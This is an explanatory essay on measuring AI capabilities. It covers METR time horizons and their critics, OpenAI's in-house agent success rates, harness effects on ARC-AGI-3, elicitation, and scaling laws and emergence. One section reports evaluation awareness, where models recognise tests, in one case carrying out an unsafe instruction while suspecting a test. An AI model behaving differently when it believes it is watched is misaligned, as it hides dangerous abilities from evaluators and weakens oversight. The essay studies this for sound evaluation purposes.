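The same difficulty affects testing. METR's staff had to read the proposed tests themselves, and experts may disagree about such work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Still, the two results show that a longer time horizon on software tasks can't be used as a measure of progress in research as a whole.

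### Scores without a pass mark

Some newer measures don't rely on pass and fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person cost the same to achieve the same improvement. AI is usually cheaper for small improvements and people for large ones.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, to gain another 1% in speed, and stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Six AI models each started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and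 Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

A contest like this has no maximum score, and a small gain still counts. But it covers one narrow problem, and further gains become harder to find as the record improves.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. This method doesn't require a supply of harder tasks or measurements of how long programmers take to complete them.

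Perplexity can miss most of the progress between models, however. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing it but objects that it measures only the first stage of training. It also depends on how each developer divides text into fragments. In OpenAI's own data, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, even though the 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period.

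### The people behind the human times

Whether a six-hour horizon means anything outside METR's tests depends on the tasks and on the people who set the times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes both.

Witkin begins with METR's own published list of differences between its tasks and real work. In METR's tasks, a program scores every result, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely short, single mistakes seldom matter much, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. METR had also rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features. On the messiest half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

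Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* acknowledges that METR found a fairly consistent trend at different levels of messiness. But even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. We therefore can't conclude from the study that the trend holds for work that messy.

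Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have solutions on the public internet. If a model has memorised some of them, its success is weaker evidence of how it would do on other tasks of the same length.

Witkin is most critical of the human completion times. METR recruited its 140 engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, it used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin says that nobody can generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers at large. He adds that paying them by the hour rewarded them for working slowly.

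The sample was small, and METR's pay scheme gave engineers a reason to work slowly unless they thought they could be the fastest. They were paid by the hour, and those who completed a task also received a bonus of half the hourly rate for each hour that people spent on it on average. The fastest engineer received the full rate for each of those hours as well. On a task that takes four hours on average, at $100 an hour, someone who finishes in four hours without being the fastest earns $600. Stretching the work to six hours raises that to $800, but finishing in three hours and being the fastest brings in $900.

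Errors in the human times would make the horizons wrong but might not change the trend. If METR's engineers took twice as long as typical professionals, for example, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this with METR's data. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between engineers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

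The analysis couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best engineers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take ordinary professionals, and its horizons for recent models would be too low. Progress would then be faster than METR estimated.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved to the January version, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time, measured from 2023 in both cases, dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thought the new tasks were better but probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

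Developers can also improve a model on the kinds of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that determined the leading models' horizons at the time, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. AI companies train their models heavily on both for commercial reasons. That could make the trend steeper than it would be for other software work, and correcting the human times wouldn't remove the effect.

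In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that AI still couldn't reliably handle fairly low-skilled computer work and that the practical impact of the gains was unclear. It never claimed a simple link between its tests and ordinary jobs. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the method's developers has since explained why he thinks the main findings withstand the criticism.

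### What AI completes at work

Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents complete tasks for their own researchers. Naam concludes from these figures that the benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from Epoch's index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted very rapid progress towards self-improving AI, overestimated the length by a factor of more than 100.

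OpenAI published its latest figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. We can roughly check Naam's figure by fitting METR's formula to these pairs of rates, treating the first group as 2.8-hour tasks and the second as 5.7-hour tasks.

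| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's partly by luck. The curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figure lies far outside their range. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's numbers upwards, which this calculation doesn't do, because he thought some failures were caused by broken tools or by researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks. Even if a tenth of all the tasks had been impossible, the implied 80% horizon in October would rise only from 16 to about 26 minutes, which is still far below the benchmark estimates.

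Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But by the table's rough figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter. If that pattern is real, agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail many short ones.

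Naam's comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the factors of 33 and 41 come from comparing workplace data with horizons that were converted from Epoch's index, not measured by METR. METR measured a horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. A like-for-like gap would probably be larger, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

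The human times aren't quite comparable either. METR's engineers were generally skilled but new to the task, and someone who already knows the field and the program may need far less time. Naam says METR was aware of this and that estimates of the difference went as high as tenfold. At that ratio, a two-hour task in METR's suite might take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. *AI 2027* had also warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's factors to about three or four, so it could explain most but not all of the gap.

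OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they may have changed their choices as the models improved. OpenAI warned of this, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rate understates the models' improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstates it if they have learned which jobs suit an agent. METR avoids this problem by giving each new model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like the researchers' actual work.

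METR tries to measure capability, while OpenAI's data record what happens when busy people delegate part of their day. A manager deciding how much checking to pay for needs OpenAI's figure. METR's is more useful to someone worried about what a determined and skilled user could do with the same model. Agents have completed some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

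Within OpenAI, success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

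## Why does a failed test not prove that an ability is absent?

A failed test shows only that a system didn't do a task under the conditions of that test, though one valid success is enough to show that it can. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, but they might have succeeded with clearer instructions, a tool they lacked or a second attempt.

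A valid success proves that a system can do a task, but failures don't prove in the same way that the system is unable to do it. A success isn't valid if the model had memorised the answer or exploited a fault in the scoring. Even a valid success is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed again.

A model that has an ability can still fail every attempt in a test by chance. If it succeeds at a task in 3% of attempts, the chance that an evaluator sees 30 failures in 30 attempts is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, which may be enough if it is easy to see which attempt worked. By the rule of three, 30 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 10%.

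This calculation also assumes that the conditions stay the same. Engineers can learn a beam's real strength by loading it until it breaks, because they know which conditions matter, such as the weight, its position, the temperature and how long the load stays on, and can test the worst combination. Nobody has such a list for an AI model. Rewording a question or letting the model keep its notes can turn a failure into a success.

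### How a finished model gains ability

Developers and users can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main methods: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, further training on selected data (fine-tuning), better harnesses, and generating many answers and choosing the best one.

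To compare these techniques, they converted each gain into training compute. The "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the compute that an unimproved model of the same kind would need to match the improved one's score. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

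| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning the model to use tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
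| Running the model as an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. For one combination of techniques in mathematics, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they thought some of the formula's estimates were implausibly high. A huge gain can mean only that extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark. Many of the gains are also limited to narrow tasks. Giving a model a calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic.

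Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure in 2025 to models trained to reason before answering. Comparing pairs such as GPT-4o and o1, it put the gain at roughly 10, with a range of 1 to 100. From two Claude models, it estimated that about half of this gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think longer. Epoch AI stressed that the estimates were very uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models shared a starting point. But the gain was unusually broad, and only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

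More recent work measures how the score changes with inference compute. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) varied how many tokens (fragments of text) an agent could use on each task. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time UK AISI had estimated with the smaller limit.

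A low token limit affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated network attacks, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the apparent pace of progress depends partly on where evaluators set the limit.

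More compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models without reasoning training plateaued, and that even ten times more inference compute didn't bring them level with models that had that training.

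The strength of a failed test as evidence also depends on the kind of task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models that had received only their initial training with the best results from further-trained models at the same compute. The models with only initial training were already close to those results on knowledge benchmarks, but far below them on reasoning and following instructions. Failing to recall a fact is therefore better evidence of a real gap than failing to reason, although a search engine may fill the gap.

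### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. A system scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for the model on the same day, differing only in the harness.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and shortens the record of a long game so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $1,000):

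| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

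The higher scores cost less. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter beat the best Standard result by 34 points.

OpenAI's July investigation into the poor results of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similarly large effect.

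The Standard score of 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all have the same minimal equipment, while the 99.9% shows how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing between models may prefer the first figure, but the second is closer to a measure of capability because it shows how the model performs when set up well. ARC Prize now reports both, and cautions that these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

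Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's. But TNW's headline goes too far, because both of Astra's scores came from a model and a harness working together, and saving the model's reasoning doesn't solve the puzzle.

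### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a beam, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model can often tell a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that implies nothing about consciousness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the newer model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for the older one. Evaluators who counted only these remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

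Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify records as tests or real conversations. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three companies compared, the newest model did best. Elicitation affected these results too, since a question that worked well for one model could leave another doing little better than guessing.

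Evaluators treat a test as a sample of how a model will behave in use. If the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the sample is biased, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the bias. The model may appear safer or less able than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second International AI Safety Report that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

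It is less clear how much this changes results in practice. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some hazards may look more like tests than others do. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

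### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators can report how hard they tried to elicit an ability. UK AISI has said that its tests understate what models can do because they use a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It kept the limit because models succeeded so often without it that the institute couldn't calculate their time horizons. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, has issued guidance for outside evaluators that covers elicitation experiments.

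Evaluators can also extrapolate from partial success. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, UK AISI found that GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 on the same budget. Evaluators who recorded only complete successes would have missed this improvement. On other cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. So if a model solves 30% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 35% with 5 million, we would expect it to solve about 52% with 50 million. UK AISI is working on better ways to make such forecasts because large runs are expensive.

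When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, projected the trend forward, and compared the result with the dangers it was concerned about. Many of its checks against underestimating the model relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR hadn't missed any useful tools or techniques.

Because a measured capability is a lower bound on what a model can do, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety margin, and some company policies include one. The developer would start protective measures, such as restricting access, before the model reached the level considered dangerous. The right size for the margin is unclear. The rise from 2 hours to 14 in UK AISI's tests would alone use up a sevenfold margin in task length, and nobody knows how much several techniques could add in combination.

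Testing again after release, as new prompts and harnesses appear, reduces the need for a large margin. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor what customers do with it and restrict dangerous uses, but it can't do this for a model whose weights it has published.

### Can anyone show that an ability is absent?

If every failure might be due to poor elicitation, no test could show that a model lacks an ability. Whatever the evaluators tried, someone could reply that a better prompt would have worked. They could say the same about a very weak model, so the argument gives a regulator no reason to treat one model differently from another.

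A plateau in scores is some evidence of a limit, but the test conditions may be the cause. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by only about four points with each of the last two increases in reasoning effort. Anyone who saw only those results might have thought the model was near its limit, even though a different harness would raise its score to almost 100%.

A claim that a model lacks an ability is more useful when it is limited to the effort a particular actor could make. Evaluators can test the claim that a small group with $10,000 and no specialist staff can't get a model to do a task with methods known today, though they can't prove that the model is unable to do it at all. For the test, they need to spend at least as much as the group could and use the best methods available to it.

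The costs can be low. UK AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so 100 attempts would cost around $1,000. In its simulated attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special technical skill. A failure at 2.5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence even about what an amateur could do. Fine-tuning costs more. At between 0.01% and 1% of GPT-4's training compute, which Davidson and colleagues put at about $50 million, it would cost $5,000 to $500,000 before wages. Evaluators can't match the budget of a large state, so their negative results are weaker evidence about what a state could do.

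Bounding the effort doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. If a model does worse because it recognises a test, an ordinary user might get better performance with no extra effort. Evaluators therefore need tests that more closely resemble real use, whatever their budget.

The bound also needs a date, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall and an actor can use techniques that others have paid to develop. For example, after OpenAI published its two settings in July, anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could use them.

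## Do new abilities appear gradually or suddenly?

A model may also fail a test because it lacks the ability, and people then want to know whether the next, larger model will have it. Engineers can often calculate how a large beam will behave from tests on small ones. AI developers can do the same for one quantity, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as training compute grows. Scores on particular tasks are much harder to predict. Some have stayed no better than guessing across several model sizes and then risen steeply, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether such jumps are real.

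### Prediction error falls smoothly

Developers call this error the loss. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities over a large body of text. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 8, or a probability of one in eight for each correct fragment, is a loss of about 2.08. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

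Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss followed a power law. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, it was roughly

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%, and each tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. A loss of 2.08 would fall to 1.85, which is like giving the correct fragment a probability of one in 6.4 instead of one in eight. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network made little difference.

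Later formulas usually add a floor, L∞, giving L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such a law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between settings. AI developers have no theory for working out where a scaling law stops applying, whereas engineers can use mechanics both to derive a beam formula and to determine its limits.

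Scaling laws have still passed some demanding tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. The prediction came from a curve fitted to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, we can't tell from it which tasks a model will be able to do. A 1% drop could come from slightly better predictions everywhere, or from much better predictions in the few places where the next fragment is the answer to a sum.

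### Reports of sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and the scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights and about five times as much training compute to show a similar rise. On the MMLU benchmark, models trained with up to about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

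On the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3's scores stayed flat across several model sizes. Even the largest model did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did much better with the same basic design and about eight times the compute, so the flat scores had not shown a limit of that design.

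Wei and colleagues didn't think that each ability had a fixed threshold. Better training data, for example, might let a smaller model acquire it.

### The effect of the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If the model earns a mark only when every step is right, its expected score is pⁿ. For a task of ten steps:

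| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while success on the whole task grows more than eightfold. A small test also misses early improvement. At an accuracy of 0.50 per step, the model completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

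Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size. When they still required the whole answer to be correct but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that included many of Wei's examples, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

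Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump on purpose. A series of image-processing networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. Some apparent jumps could also be due to chance, because there are so many tasks, scoring rules and model families to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the published emergent abilities were probably artefacts, not that such abilities are impossible.

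Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that missing partial credit was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking also has a threshold, since a model gets no credit until the correct option becomes its most probable one.

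### Do smoother scores remove the jumps?

A score can also improve smoothly without the model getting any better at the task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, criticise the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

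In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even with a continuous measure of probability. Du and colleagues believe that such abilities appear when the loss falls below a certain level. If so, ability can rise suddenly while loss falls smoothly. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues instead explain the apparent new abilities as a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt.

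In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found a further reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They traced how a score is calculated, step by step, in five families of models. On a science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they measured the probability relative to the wrong options, and it fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong. Using the Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability.

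Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%, it switches to the wrong answer even though it has become better at predicting the correct one. A forecaster would have to predict both changes.

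The scoring rule therefore explains the jumps in arithmetic well, because those answers have several digits and every digit must be right. It explains less about multiple-choice tests.

### When only the finished task counts

Even where the scoring rule fully explains a jump, the jump may matter to people who use the model. Snell and colleagues point out that the most relevant measure may be all-or-nothing in many practical and policy settings. A customer can't use a payment system that fails at the last step, and a thief gains little from completing nine steps of a ten-step break-in. If a model's success rate on each step rises gradually from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%, which makes it more useful or more dangerous.

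Longer tasks have steeper thresholds. In a 32-step task, such as UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a 90% success rate per step would give a 3% chance of completing the whole task, and a 99% rate would give 72%. Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly, since an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. If an agent with an 80% success rate per step could detect every failure and repeat the step once, its rate would rise to 96%, and its chance of completing a ten-step task would rise from 11% to 66%. A better harness could therefore take a system across the threshold without any change in the model.

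Other uses have no such threshold. A programmer may find a draft useful even if it is only 90% correct and fix the rest by hand, so partial credit is a fair measure of the model's value to her.

Even forecasters who know that the underlying improvement is smooth can still misjudge performance on the whole task. On a task with 100 steps, accuracy of 0.97 per step gives a 5% chance of success, and 0.99 gives 37%, so an error of two percentage points in the per-step forecast changes the forecast for the whole task by a factor of about seven.

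### Predicting a task score in advance

OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 as well. Before training ended, it recorded predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, which avoids the worst effects of all-or-nothing marking. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and reports that the predictions were very accurate for one group and nearly as good for four others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI shows the fit in a graph but doesn't state the size of the error.

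OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate their success rates. A new ability would be most likely to show up on those problems. OpenAI also admits that some abilities remain hard to predict. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet without being swayed by its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better.

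Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested predictions on past results. On BIG-Bench, the error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but far larger for a few, especially those with multiple-choice scoring.

Most outsiders can't train a series of models to fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead. They found that three factors explained about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and the largest factor alone explained nearly 80%. They fitted S-shaped curves that linked these factors to performance on harder tasks.

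For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, among them unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions had a much lower mean squared error than those based on training compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and report that the predictions held up well on 20 models that did not yet exist at the time.

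This method predicts one set of scores from another, so a forecaster still has to know or guess how a future model will do on the standard benchmarks. It also works best when some of the weaker models already score slightly above chance. The results for AI agents are less certain, because the test set contained only the top tenth of models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Snell and colleagues studied the harder case in which every available model is still guessing. Fine-tuning a model on a task lets it rise above chance at a higher loss, and more training examples raise that loss further. The researchers fine-tuned partly trained versions of a small open model on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it back to the few examples in a normal prompt. On four benchmarks, their predictions of the loss at which the ability would appear were accurate to within 0.1.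 In some cases, they could make these predictions using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

If the loss is about 2 and Kaplan's exponent applies, reducing it by 0.1 takes roughly 2.8 times the compute, so an error of 0.1 in the loss would use up much of a fourfold lead. Many of the actual errors were smaller than that. Snell and colleagues also knew that the abilities did eventually appear, whereas someone looking at a new task doesn't know whether the ability will emerge at all.

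### How often the predictions fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On each of the others, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, results were noisy, no trend appeared, or scores improved suddenly.

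Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one research group's set-up but followed a clean curve in another's. The set-ups differed in model design, question format and the number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on a different text could even reverse which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and think that better methods may solve some of these problems.

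The 39% figure doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding that more than half of the tasks were fairly predictable. Lourie and colleagues checked whether results followed a particular simple form, while Epoch AI measured how far its forecasts were from the actual scores. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and finds that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularities without removing them. It also cites evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their size and architecture differ. Developers often change the data from one model to the next, which makes forecasting harder.

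### Does reinforcement learning follow the same laws?

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software rewards the successful attempts. The older scaling laws describe how well a network predicts text, so they may not apply to this kind of training.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that an S-curve fits the success rate more reliably than a power law does. One form of it is

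R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The fits became stable only after the researchers left out about the first 1,500 hours of chip time.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most training runs with limited compute end long before performance reaches its ceiling. For these runs, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. Forecasts were very reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute, but less steady in coding and planning.

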